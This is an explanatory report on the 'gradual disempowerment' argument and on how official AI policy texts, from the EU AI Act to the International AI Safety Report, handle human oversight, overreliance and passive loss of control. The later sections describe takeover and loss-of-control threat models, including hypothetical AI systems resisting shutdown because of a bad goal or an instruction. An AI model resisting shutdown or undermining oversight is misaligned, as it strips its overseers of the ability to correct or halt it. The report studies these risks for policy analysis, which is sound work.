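# How gradual disempowerment was rendered in official AI policy vocabulary

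## What gradual disempowerment claims and how to recognise it in an official text

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that incremental progress in artificial intelligence could cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and states, effectively for good, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea that January in *Gradual Disempowerment* and contrasted it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers had more often discussed. In July they published a peer-reviewed version at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

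Governments, regulators and international bodies seldom use the phrase "gradual disempowerment". They write instead about systemic risk, loss of control, overreliance, human autonomy and human agency, and they call for human oversight or societal resilience. Several of these terms were in official use by 2019, years before the paper. Readers therefore need an exact statement of the claim, and a way to tell it from ideas that only sound similar, to judge how much of it official texts express.

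### How the argument runs

AI researchers normally use "alignment" for the match between what an AI system does and what its designers or users want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societal systems. They call an economy aligned to the degree that it produces what people want, and a state aligned to the degree that it governs in its citizens' interests. They start from the premise that the economy, culture and states are currently somewhat aligned with human interests, with plenty of exceptions.

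Explicit and implicit alignment keep the economy, the state and culture serving human interests. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing one product over another. Implicit alignment comes from these systems' need for people. A firm that depends on workers has to pay them enough to keep them, and a government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers cannot neglect all of them for long. Culture also depends on people, since a way of life that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts much of the argument but praises its point that once AI makes human labour obsolete, a culture no longer has to keep people alive and productive in order to spread.

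Explicit and implicit alignment also reinforce each other. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a vote carries more weight when voters also fund and staff the state. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect both kinds of alignment to weaken as societal systems depend less on human labour and thought.

Competition reduces the need for people. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, CBS News illustrates this pressure with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. A technology company starts selling robots that make hammers far faster than the line workers, along with software agents that can run the business side. An owner who keeps the human staff then has to compete with owners who do not. Kulveit and colleagues expect people in charge of ministries, media companies and armies to face much the same choice. They expect those who keep relying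 on people to lose ground to those who switch to AI, so the overall result can come about without anyone wanting it.

Past automation is only partly reassuring. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others for people to move into, whereas the paper is about machines that compete with people in almost every social function, including decision-making, art and companionship.

Once human participation falls away, the systems drift from human interests for two reasons. People have fewer ways to correct them, and the systems already reward some outcomes that people do not want, which AI may pursue more effectively than human staff did. For example, a media company that earns money from attention already has a reason to publish clickbait, and cheap machine labour lets it publish much more and tailor it more closely to each reader.

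The drift then spreads between systems. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes make further replacement easier, which raises profits again. The same links undermine the obvious remedies. If wages collapse and the public looks to the state for redistribution, the state takes on a burden that the labour market used to share, just as its own reasons to serve the public are weakening. If people then count on democratic culture to discipline the state, they are relying on a culture that machines increasingly produce. Each remedy looks sensible to a specialist in one field, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that all of the systems will lose their dependence on people at about the same time.

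At the end of this process, people can no longer control meaningful resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case they cannot keep themselves alive. The argument is based on reasoning about incentives and on historical analogy, and no experiment tests it. The paper is better read as a description of a mechanism than as a probabilistic forecast.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

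The paper's clearest example is public finance. Most modern governments are funded largely by taxes on what their citizens earn and spend. This gives them a selfish reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content, because an unproductive or rebellious population pays less tax. If AI systems did most of the work and the government drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the voters would no longer endanger its own income.

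Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on taxing their people. The comparison shows that the incentive is real, but not what it will lead to. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them since, while many other oil states have been far less responsive to their people. An AI-funded state might become even less responsive than any oil state has, because even a dictator today needs soldiers who obey, whereas such a state could replace its officials and security forces as well as its taxpayers.

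Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the human share of influence shrinks, though people may live as well as before, or better. The AI-funded government might run excellent hospitals and pay generous benefits, but its citizens would have lost the means to insist on them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure their own basic needs or safety. The government stops paying or protecting them, and they cannot make it resume. Kulveit and colleagues draw the same distinction for the economy, where people might at first grow richer while controlling a falling share of economic activity, and AI-run industry might later outbid them for land and energy.

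Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two to see in official statistics. Income, life expectancy and satisfaction with public services could all improve while it happens, and a government that monitors the effects of AI only through such measures would then judge those effects to be good.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, offered a historical parallel in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth; kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. The parallel helps readers picture people losing their influence while keeping their titles and comfort. It is loose in one respect, since English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not only through quiet economic change.

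### What the claim is not

In a takeover, an AI system or a group of them acquires power against human wishes, usually fast and usually by deception or force. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, an essay that a co-author of *Gradual disempowerment* wrote about a year after the paper, contrasts cases where "the AI suddenly seizes power" with cases where "we gradually hand over power". It places the two on a spectrum, with many cases in between where people hand over power through recklessness or negligence. The two can also occur together, so an official text that mentions both isn't necessarily confusing them. In the online discussion of the paper, one of its authors conceded that it says little about the connection and added that gradual disempowerment may make a takeover more likely.

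Gradual disempowerment can result entirely from lawful use of AI by people doing their jobs, whereas misuse requires someone with bad intentions, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank or design a pathogen. Controls on who may use a system, or on what it will help with, therefore do little to prevent gradual disempowerment.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to distinguish from the concentration of power in a few human hands. Kulveit and colleagues treat the two as different problems because they claim that humans in general lose influence, eventually including owners and officials. Davidson accepts that the mechanism differs from a coup, since elites could let markets and competition run until everyone else had lost their influence. But he doubts that the elites would then lose theirs, which is among the main objections to the argument. An official warning that a handful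 of companies may dominate the AI market is about how power is divided among humans, and does not by itself address whether humans will keep it.

Systemic collapse is another related idea. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, discusses Kulveit and colleagues alongside the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argues that AI wears down economic and political systems until they lose their resilience and become more likely to collapse. Both accounts are gradual, but the institutions in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues may work very efficiently while no longer serving people. Measures that help a society absorb shocks and recover are well suited to the danger of collapse, but it is much less obvious how they would help against gradual disempowerment.

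### Five elements to look for

The five elements below are a reading aid compiled for this report from the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The paper does not present them as a checklist, and no official body has agreed to them as a standard.

1. The loss is collective. The paper concerns humanity's influence over its economy, culture and states. A passage about harm to a user, a patient or an employee does not contain this element, however many such people there are, unless it also covers what people can decide or steer together.

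2. The loss comes from displaced human participation and needs no power-seeking AI. Machines take over work and judgement that people used to supply, and the people's leverage goes with it. What the first International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight though no system resists them, comes close to this element.

3. Societal systems reinforce one another's drift. The paper's abstract gives the pattern: economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters economic and political behaviour in turn. A list of separate effects on jobs, media and elections falls short of this, because the element lies in the links between them.

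4. The loss is effectively irreversible and possibly existential. Both versions of the paper have this in the abstract. The reason follows from the mechanism: people would need votes, money and public argument to reverse the process, and these are the things that stop working. "Existential" covers human extinction and also a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

5. Aligning individual AI systems is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for making a system follow its designers' intentions will not prevent the outcome. A perfectly obedient system still replaces the worker whose job it does, and it obeys an operator who is under competitive pressure to replace more of them. Davidson disputes this point in particular, since he thinks well-aligned AI would give people the warnings and the help they need.

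Some elements are better evidence than others that a text describes gradual disempowerment. Collective loss and irreversibility appear in most accounts of existential risk, including sudden takeover, so a text with only those two might be about almost any catastrophe. Displaced participation and mutual reinforcement are the mechanisms particular to this argument. The claim that aligning single systems is not enough matters most for policy, because much of AI regulation consists of duties to test, document and supervise individual models or products.

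Official guidance often contains sentences like "Users may rely too much on AI advice." This is true, and the harm can be serious, but it is far from what gradual disempowerment claims. The loss falls on individual users, and nothing connects one system with another. Users still make the decisions, with poor help, so nobody has lost a place in the process, although this sort of reliance might be an early step towards that. The mistake can also be corrected by training the user or improving the product. Overreliance means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, so it shrinks as the system gets better. But a more reliable system is also a stronger reason to do without the person, so an engineer who completely solved overreliance by improving the product might speed up gradual disempowerment.

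The sentence would have to change a great deal to contain all five elements, though it would not need the word "disempowerment". It might read: "As firms, public bodies and media each replace human judgement with AI, the public may permanently lose its ability to steer any of them, even if every system works as intended, because losing influence over one weakens its influence over the others."

Many people now understand gradual disempowerment as deskilling, the loss of human abilities, above all critical thinking, through constant deference to AI. The CBS News article conflates this with the displacement of human labour and decision-making. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* lists deskilling as one reading of the term but does not fully accept that reading, or that deskilling must lead to total disempowerment. The original argument does not depend on deskilling,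 because people could remain just as capable and still lose their influence if machines were more capable and cheaper. A passage on declining skills may describe something that makes the process worse, but it does not by itself describe the mechanism or the outcome.

### Adoption, overlap and shared wording

An official text can stand in three relations to the claim, and the differences are easy to lose when the vocabulary is so similar.

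An official text has adopted the concept if it contains all five elements, or clearly depends on them, whether or not the phrase appears. A footnote to Kulveit and colleagues is good evidence that the drafters knew the argument, but it does not prove adoption, because they may have cited the paper for a smaller point about jobs or culture. The drafters do not have to believe the outcome is likely. In the later essay, one of the authors remarks that the paper both introduced a concept and argued that what it described could happen and be catastrophic. A government report that set out the whole scenario and attributed it to "some experts" would have adopted the concept without taking a position on the argument.

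Overlap means that a text contains some of the elements, perhaps for unrelated reasons. An example from outside government is the account that Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, gives in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* He and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled three mechanisms by which AI could erode human agency. Automation may remove humans from decisions; AI systems may in effect join the groups that decide; or, most subtly, they may leave the decision to humans but determine which options the humans see. Boudreaux concludes that thousands or millions of reasonable delegations could add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. That is collective loss through displaced participation, with no hostile machine, and it is very close to the paper's claim. Yet none of the three mechanisms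 depends on the economy, culture and the state weakening one another. He also describes a threshold past which humans are no longer in charge, but this is a weaker idea than irreversibility because people might be able to regain control. The warning signs he would measure, such as how often humans override an AI recommendation, belong to the older vocabulary of human oversight.

Shared wording means that two texts use the same term for different things. "Systemic risk" is the most misleading case. Kulveit and colleagues use it in the first sentence of their abstract for risks that arise from the way whole societal systems work. In the European Union's AI Act, it is a legal category for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. "Control" and "autonomy" are similarly ambiguous, because a text may use either to describe a person's relationship to a product or a society's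 relationship to its institutions.

As the phrase "gradual disempowerment" spreads, writers use it for any slow loss of human power, including kinds that the original paper doubts or leaves aside. Its appearance in a document therefore does not by itself show that the document makes the paper's argument.

A text from before January 2025 cannot have adopted the paper's claim, so any resemblance shows at most that officials and researchers had noticed the same problem. A resemblance in a later text could come from the paper, but it could equally come from an older official phrase still in use. A citation would be stronger evidence of adoption, as would a distinctive part of the argument, such as the idea of a state that no longer needs its taxpayers.

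## Human agency, human oversight and overreliance in official texts, 2019–2024

Official bodies had been writing about human agency, human oversight and overreliance for almost six years when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025. Five texts contain most of this vocabulary. An expert group wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI for the European Commission in 2019. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature. That year the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also revised its AI principles, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a risk guide for generative AI.

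The drafters wanted people to be able to trust AI products, states to respect rights when they used AI, and organisations to manage the risks of the tools they adopted. These concerns were narrower than humanity's long-run influence. The texts differ in whom they protect, what they regulate (a person, a system or a decision), who has to act, and what remedy follows a failure to act.

### Human agency and individual autonomy

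The High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its Guidelines on 8 April 2019. An earlier draft had drawn more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and one of its requirements is titled "human agency and oversight". The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) traces the Guidelines in particular to work by the EU's advisory group on ethics in science and by its Fundamental Rights Agency. These sources help explain why the requirement starts with the individual.

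PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, a page from a European research project on technology ethics and law, reproduces the central passage. AI systems should support people's autonomy and decision-making, and should be "enablers to a democratic, flourishing and equitable society by supporting the user's agency". In this wording, society benefits through what each system does for its user. The negative half of the requirement is framed in the same way. SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a same-day summary from a British technology-law society, states that AI should not "decrease, limit or misguide human autonomy".

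The requirement therefore protects users and regulates the AI system. The group wrote for developers, suppliers and organisations that use AI, and gave them a pilot checklist to adapt to their own case. One question on the list is whether they have considered how tasks are divided between staff and an AI system used at work. An employer could answer yes and still give nearly all the tasks to the system. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the checklist and gain no legal protection by completing it. According to the Guidelines, as quoted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, compliance with the list "is not evidence of legal compliance".

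The OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) the following month, and ministers last revised it in May 2024. The current version has the same pair of terms. It lists "autonomy of individuals" as a value, alongside dignity and privacy, and gives "capacity for human agency and oversight" as an example of a safeguard for those values. The 2024 revision extended the safeguards to misuse and to uses outside a system's intended purpose, and added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. These additions deal with systems that go wrong or that people misuse, whereas the paper by Kulveit and colleagues is largely about what happens when systems work well.

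Under the OECD principles, the duties fall on "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system at any stage from design to retirement. They should give anyone adversely affected by a system enough information to challenge its output. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they express a political commitment that member governments expect one another to do their best to carry out.

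The OECD text comes closer to gradual disempowerment in its advice on labour. It advises governments to prepare for a transformation of work and society, and to support displaced workers through training, social protection and "access to new opportunities in the labour market". This advice assumes that new opportunities will exist. If they don't, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, social protection could still keep displaced workers out of poverty, but it would not restore their leverage.

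The Framework Convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius uses "individual autonomy" in place of "human agency". A July 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), includes "human agency and oversight" in square brackets as one option for the preamble, but the phrase does not appear in the final preamble or the treaty's principles. Article 7 obliges states to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy", and Article 8 calls for adequate "transparency and oversight requirements" without specifying that the overseer must be human.

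The Convention also protects democratic institutions, which makes it the most collective of the five texts. Article 5 requires states to take measures that seek to prevent AI from being used to undermine those institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. That wording suggests deliberate misuse. But states must also seek to protect democratic processes more generally, including people's participation in public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. A government could read this as covering a slow, unintended loss of influence, though the article does not require that reading.

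The preamble expresses concern about people's "full, equal and effective participation in economic, social, cultural and political affairs" in the context of discrimination, which may leave women and people in vulnerable situations with a smaller part in public life than others. This inequality would not arise if everyone lost influence to the same degree. The phrase is easy to misread because it closely resembles the paper's own list of economy, culture and states.

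The Convention binds the states that join it, which must apply it to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each state chooses whether to apply the Convention's principles or take other suitable measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI provides fuller remedies than the Guidelines or the OECD principles. Where AI has led to a violation of human rights, affected people should have enough information to contest the decision and an effective way to complain to an authority. States must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the treaty, argues that principles such as individual autonomy can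 guide the development of human rights standards. Courts might therefore interpret autonomy more broadly in time, but the remedies would still depend on a violation of someone's rights.

The negotiators knew at least something about the AI safety debate, but they kept to the established language of rights. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration, from the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, among the statements that inspired the negotiations.

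### Human oversight as a legal duty

Human oversight had a precedent in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which provides for human intervention in some automated decisions. The AI Act turned this idea into a requirement for product design. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that companies take cues from the earlier regulation.

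Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and many AI components that keep regulated products safe. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after providers have met the Act's other requirements.

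Providers must also supply the system in such a way that the overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

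At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's own duties, "deployer" being the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they introduce a high-risk system at work, and deployers in many sensitive fields must tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the authorities. But the article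 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it doesn't specify how many reviewers they need or how long a reviewer should spend on each case.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act regulate systems one at a time, placing duties on providers and deployers to protect the people a particular system could harm. The Act deals with systemic risk separately.

No provider or deployer is yet under these high-risk duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July of that year the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The current dates are:

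- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I;
- 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems that public authorities use and that were already on the market or in service before the relevant date above.

Other systems already on the market are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Legislators attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. They also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of it, and now have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level.

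Once the high-risk duties apply, the main sanction is a penalty under national law. It can be a fine, a warning or a non-monetary measure, and it must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". People can also complain to the authority that supervises the market and, for some decisions, ask for an explanation. These remedies are much stronger than anything in the 2019 Guidelines but, like the Guidelines, they address complaints about what a system did to someone.

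### Overreliance and automation bias

The concept of overreliance came to AI policy from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 1999 conference paper by K. L. Mosier and L. J. Skitka on automation bias, a problem already familiar from aviation. A pilot who trusts a faulty automated warning makes a mistake on a particular flight, and better training or a clearer display might prevent another mistake. The concept suits problems like this, in which the human is supposed to remain in charge but does so poorly.

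Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but someone can be fully aware of it and still accept almost every recommendation. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 reviews experiments on how people behave in practice. Article 14 sensibly doesn't require a specific rate of overrides, since the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong.

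The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, AI 600-1 (2024), lists twelve risks and places overreliance under one of them, "Human-AI Configuration". This category covers interactions between a person and a system in which the person attributes human qualities to the system, distrusts it without good reason, relies on it too much or becomes emotionally entangled with it. NIST suggested actions for organisations that develop or use generative AI. Because the framework is voluntary, it provides no remedy for people harmed by an organisation's failure to follow it.

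In a footnote, NIST offers one possible way to group the twelve risks, based partly on the interim version of the International AI Safety Report. It places Human-AI Configuration, which includes overreliance, under misuse by humans, and places data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property under societal risks. Misuse is an odd category for overreliance, since people who trust a system too much seldom mean any harm. The grouping also separates overreliance from the effects it could have on society when many people rely on AI.

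NIST recognised that some risks go beyond a single system or organisation, such as effects on labour markets and "algorithmic monocultures", in which many institutions use the same model and so tend to fail in the same way. It also noted that some risks develop over long periods, and that measures suited to one model may not suit these wider risks. But it limited its guide to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. NIST would probably have excluded gradual disempowerment under that rule, even if the paper on it had already existed.

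### A stop button on every decision

In a hypothetical case, a public agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. An AI system recommends an outcome for each claim, and a trained reviewer with a stop button approves or overrides every recommendation. The reviewers override 8% of the recommendations in the first year and 0.5% a few years later. Meanwhile, the caseworkers who could decide a claim unaided retire or find other jobs, and the agency replaces them with people who have only reviewed the system's recommendations.

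The fall in overrides doesn't show whether reviewers are catching the system's errors. If the error rate has also fallen from 8% to 0.5%, they may be catching every one. But if the system is still wrong about 4% of claims, they correct at most 500 of its 4,000 errors, and at least 3,500 claimants get the wrong decision. To find out which is true, the agency would need experienced people to decide a sample of claims without seeing the system's recommendations, but those people are leaving.

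On paper, the agency's safeguards are nearly complete. The reviewers have instructions, training on automation bias and the authority to override the system, and the stop button works. The agency tells claimants that it uses AI, and a claimant who gets the wrong decision can contest it. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act are meant for this kind of error.

Even if the system is excellent and claimants are better off than before, the agency has become a different institution. If a reviewer halts the system, the agency stops deciding claims, because its staff can no longer handle them by hand. The reviewer keeps the legal power to halt it, but the agency can hardly let anyone use that power. The old caseworkers could also warn a minister that a new rule was unworkable, refuse to apply it or go on strike. Reviewers have much less leverage, because the agency can train replacements in a few weeks.

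If the tax office, the immigration service, the banks and most large employers also came to depend on AI, each could show an inspector a trained reviewer and a working stop button. The inspector, examining one system at a time, would approve them all. Article 14 does not require anyone to count how many institutions could still operate without AI, or to ask whether the public could still change what those institutions do. A claimant can challenge a decision on her own benefits, but she has no comparable way to complain that the public has lost control over the agency.

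The illustration shows only that such an outcome is compatible with formal oversight. It is no evidence that agencies are already on this path.

### What enforced oversight would preserve

A defender of the AI Act can reasonably reply that requiring a competent person with real authority to supervise every high-risk system keeps institutions dependent on people, and so supports the institutions' implicit alignment. The law also binds competitors equally, so a bank that keeps its reviewers is not at a disadvantage to one that would otherwise dismiss them to save money. This directly counters the competitive pressure central to the gradual disempowerment argument.

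On this view it doesn't matter much that the law regulates single systems. Fire codes also apply to one building at a time, yet they make a whole city safer. The agency in the illustration might be breaking the law, because a reviewer who could not decide a claim unaided arguably lacks the "necessary competence" to judge whether the system has decided it correctly. If inspectors agreed, the agency would have to keep or train people who could do the work themselves. The duty to suspend a risky system is another reason to have such people, since an agency that can't work without the system will be reluctant to suspend it.

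The reply depends on what regulators can check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats as open problems how to define "effective" oversight and how to tell whether overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits well enough. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a piece of compliance advice for smaller companies, lists as one gap that teams treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Supervisors have begun to fill in the details. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, for example, has a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. An inspector who wanted to preserve competence would have to test whether reviewers can catch errors and decide cases without help.

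Even under strict enforcement, the agency would keep its reviewers because the law required it to, while its work no longer depended on them. Such jobs last only as long as legislators defend them against organisations that see reviewers as a cost, and Kulveit and colleagues expect voters' influence over legislators to weaken too. The Digital Omnibus is a mild example of this pressure, since legislators cited a heavier compliance burden than they had expected. It is weak evidence on its own, because the standards really were late and the legislators said they did not intend to reduce protection. The high-risk duties also leave out most art, entertainment and companionship, so they would do little for culture.

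*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal by the researcher Ben Green to move from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions, which would bring oversight closer to the collective problem. An agency would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, and the plan would then need democratic review and approval. In the illustration, the public or its representatives could ask, before the caseworkers had left, whether the agency should give up its ability to decide claims unaided. Separate approvals could still miss the combined effect on all institutions, but the public would have a say in each one.

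### Scores on the five elements

All five texts predate the paper, so the scores can only show overlap. In the table, "partly" means the text contains something close to the element, usually for another purpose. The scores for the Guidelines and the AI Act cover only the provisions discussed above.

| Text | Collective loss | Displaced participation | Systems reinforce one another | Irreversible loss | Aligning single systems is not enough |
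|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines: human agency and oversight | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| AI Act: Articles 14 and 26 | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| OECD Recommendation | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Council of Europe Convention | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| NIST generative AI profile | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |

The Convention comes closest to covering the collective element because it protects democratic institutions as well as persons. It covers displaced participation less well, since it mentions employment only in the preamble, as one of several wider impacts to consider. The OECD principles address displacement most openly, but treat it as a difficult transition for workers. In the AI Act, automation bias describes a person who still takes part in a decision but contributes little to it, which is at most an early stage of displacement.

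The partial scores in the last column are generous, because none of these provisions amounts to the paper's full claim. The OECD's labour advice implies that even trustworthy AI can put people out of work, and NIST accepted that measures for a single model may not address wider risks. The Convention's provision on bans allows for the possibility that some uses are unacceptable however well the system works.

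None of the texts describes mutual reinforcement. The closest wording is in the Convention's preamble, which calls human rights, democracy and the rule of law "inherently interwoven" but does not describe how a loss in one area might spread to another. The texts also omit irreversibility, which would have been hard to fit in because overrides, stop buttons, complaints and retraining are useful only while people can still put things right.

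## Passive loss of control in the first International AI Safety Report and its forerunners, 2023–2025

In October 2023 British officials described how people could hand one important decision after another to AI systems and so lose the ability to put things right. In January 2025 the first International AI Safety Report called this "passive" loss of control. The term is the closest official wording to gradual disempowerment, although the report was finished before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper.

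### Handing over control in the British papers of 2023

*Frontier AI* was a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. According to its landing page (UK government, 2023), it was published on 25 October and did not represent government policy. The paper gives two factors that could contribute to loss of control: humans may increasingly hand important decisions to AI systems and find it harder to take them back, and AI systems may actively seek more influence. Both could happen together, since giving a system control over many decisions would make it easier for that system to gain more influence.

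The handover of control starts with ordinary decisions. Organisations already use AI systems that cause unexpected harm, because the systems cost less than human judgement or work at least as well. Recommendation algorithms, for example, increase the consumption of extremist content. As AI systems improve, the economic and competitive reasons to use them grow. People also trust them too readily. In a Deloitte survey that the paper cites, 43% of generative AI users wrongly believed that its output was always factually correct. People then come to rely too heavily on AI for more critical tasks.

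The UK government paper's next argument goes beyond the guidelines and laws on human oversight. It argues that once economic production depends on AI, keeping or restoring human control becomes more expensive. AI may also change complex systems, such as financial markets, in ways that people barely understand, which would make removing the AI risky. Society could end up moving against its long-term interests without any developer intending it. The paper compares the problem to climate change, which many people recognise but cannot stop.

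That is most of a gradual disempowerment story, but the paper refers to handing control to "misaligned" systems, which suggests that well-aligned ones would be safe. This differs less from Kulveit and colleagues than it appears to, because the paper's glossary defines alignment by human values as well as intentions. A recommendation algorithm that makes its owner money by spreading extremist videos therefore counts as misaligned, even though it does what the owner wants. But the passage would not cover a system that did useful work and offended nobody's values, however many people it replaced.

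A companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), lists overreliance separately from loss of control. It uses the word to mean that humans give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on systems they do not fully understand. The annex includes this among the proposed routes to catastrophic or existential harm, while noting that many experts consider existential risk from AI very unlikely. It describes the danger that the systems fail and nobody can contain the consequences, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry just as much about systems that keep working.

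One of the annex's five scenarios for 2030 comes closer to that worry. In it, many users consider the AI systems technically safe, but automation raises unemployment and poverty. The public reacts angrily, and ministers have to consider whether to tax the gains from automation. People have lost jobs and income, but they can still put pressure on their government.

The summit paid attention to the capabilities of AI systems. In the UK government (2023) summary of its roundtable on loss of control, current systems are "relatively easily controlled" because they need human prompting and generally fail at planning over time. These are reasons to think that a system could not break free, but they don't limit how many decisions people might choose to give it.

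### How the 2025 report defines passive loss of control

Countries at the summit agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had reviewed the British discussion paper, chaired the work. His team published an interim version in May 2024 for a second summit in Seoul, and a restructured and expanded version, the full International AI Safety Report (2025), the following January. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The report is official in that governments supported it, but the writers had full discretion over the content and governments did not have to agree with it.

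In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and meaningful oversight then lapses. According to the International AI Safety Report, this can happen because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to allow or incentivise oversight, or because people strongly trust the systems and stop checking them when no one requires it.

Suppose a bank uses AI to set the interest rates on its loans. If the system changes the rates every second, nobody can review a change before it takes effect. If reviewing a change takes an analyst a week, the bank can oversee the system but has little reason to. And if the rates have looked sensible for years, the analysts may stop checking them.

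The analysts who have stopped looking do not quite fit the report's definition of loss of control. The International AI Safety Report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways, and a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Analysts who could resume their reviews tomorrow still have control in this sense. They would lose it if the bank could no longer staff the reviews or afford to halt the system. The British paper of 2023 explains this step better than the International AI Safety Report, which named passive loss of control, because it describes the rising cost of restoring human control.

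A diagram in the report sorts loss of control scenarios by two questions:

- Do AI systems actively undermine human control? If they do not, the loss is passive.
- If they do, did someone design or instruct them to do so? The answer separates intentional from unintentional active loss of control.

An intentional active loss would occur if someone who believes that humanity should give way to superior machines instructed an AI system to resist being shut down. The loss would be unintentional if the system resisted shutdown because its training gave it the wrong goal. According to the diagram's caption, researchers had given most of their attention to unintentional active scenarios, and the field has no standard terminology. The caption also includes a related distinction between sudden "decisive" scenarios and gradual "accumulative" ones. Those terms describe how fast a loss unfolds, while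 "active" and "passive" describe what the AI systems do. An AI system could undermine human control slowly, so a gradual loss isn't necessarily passive.

### Automation bias and competitive pressure

The International AI Safety Report bases its concern about passive loss of control partly on research into automation bias, which has found many cases of people complacently accepting the recommendations of automated systems. These studies are good evidence that people stop checking, but weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario, because they don't show that whole organisations lose the ability to take decisions back. Passive loss of control can also happen when people's trust is justified, as it would be if the bank's analysts were right that the rates are sensible.

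The report also warns that, apart from any bias, companies and governments may delegate more than they would otherwise choose to, for instance to stay ahead of competitors. It treats competition as an incentive but does not argue, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that organisations which hold back will lose out.

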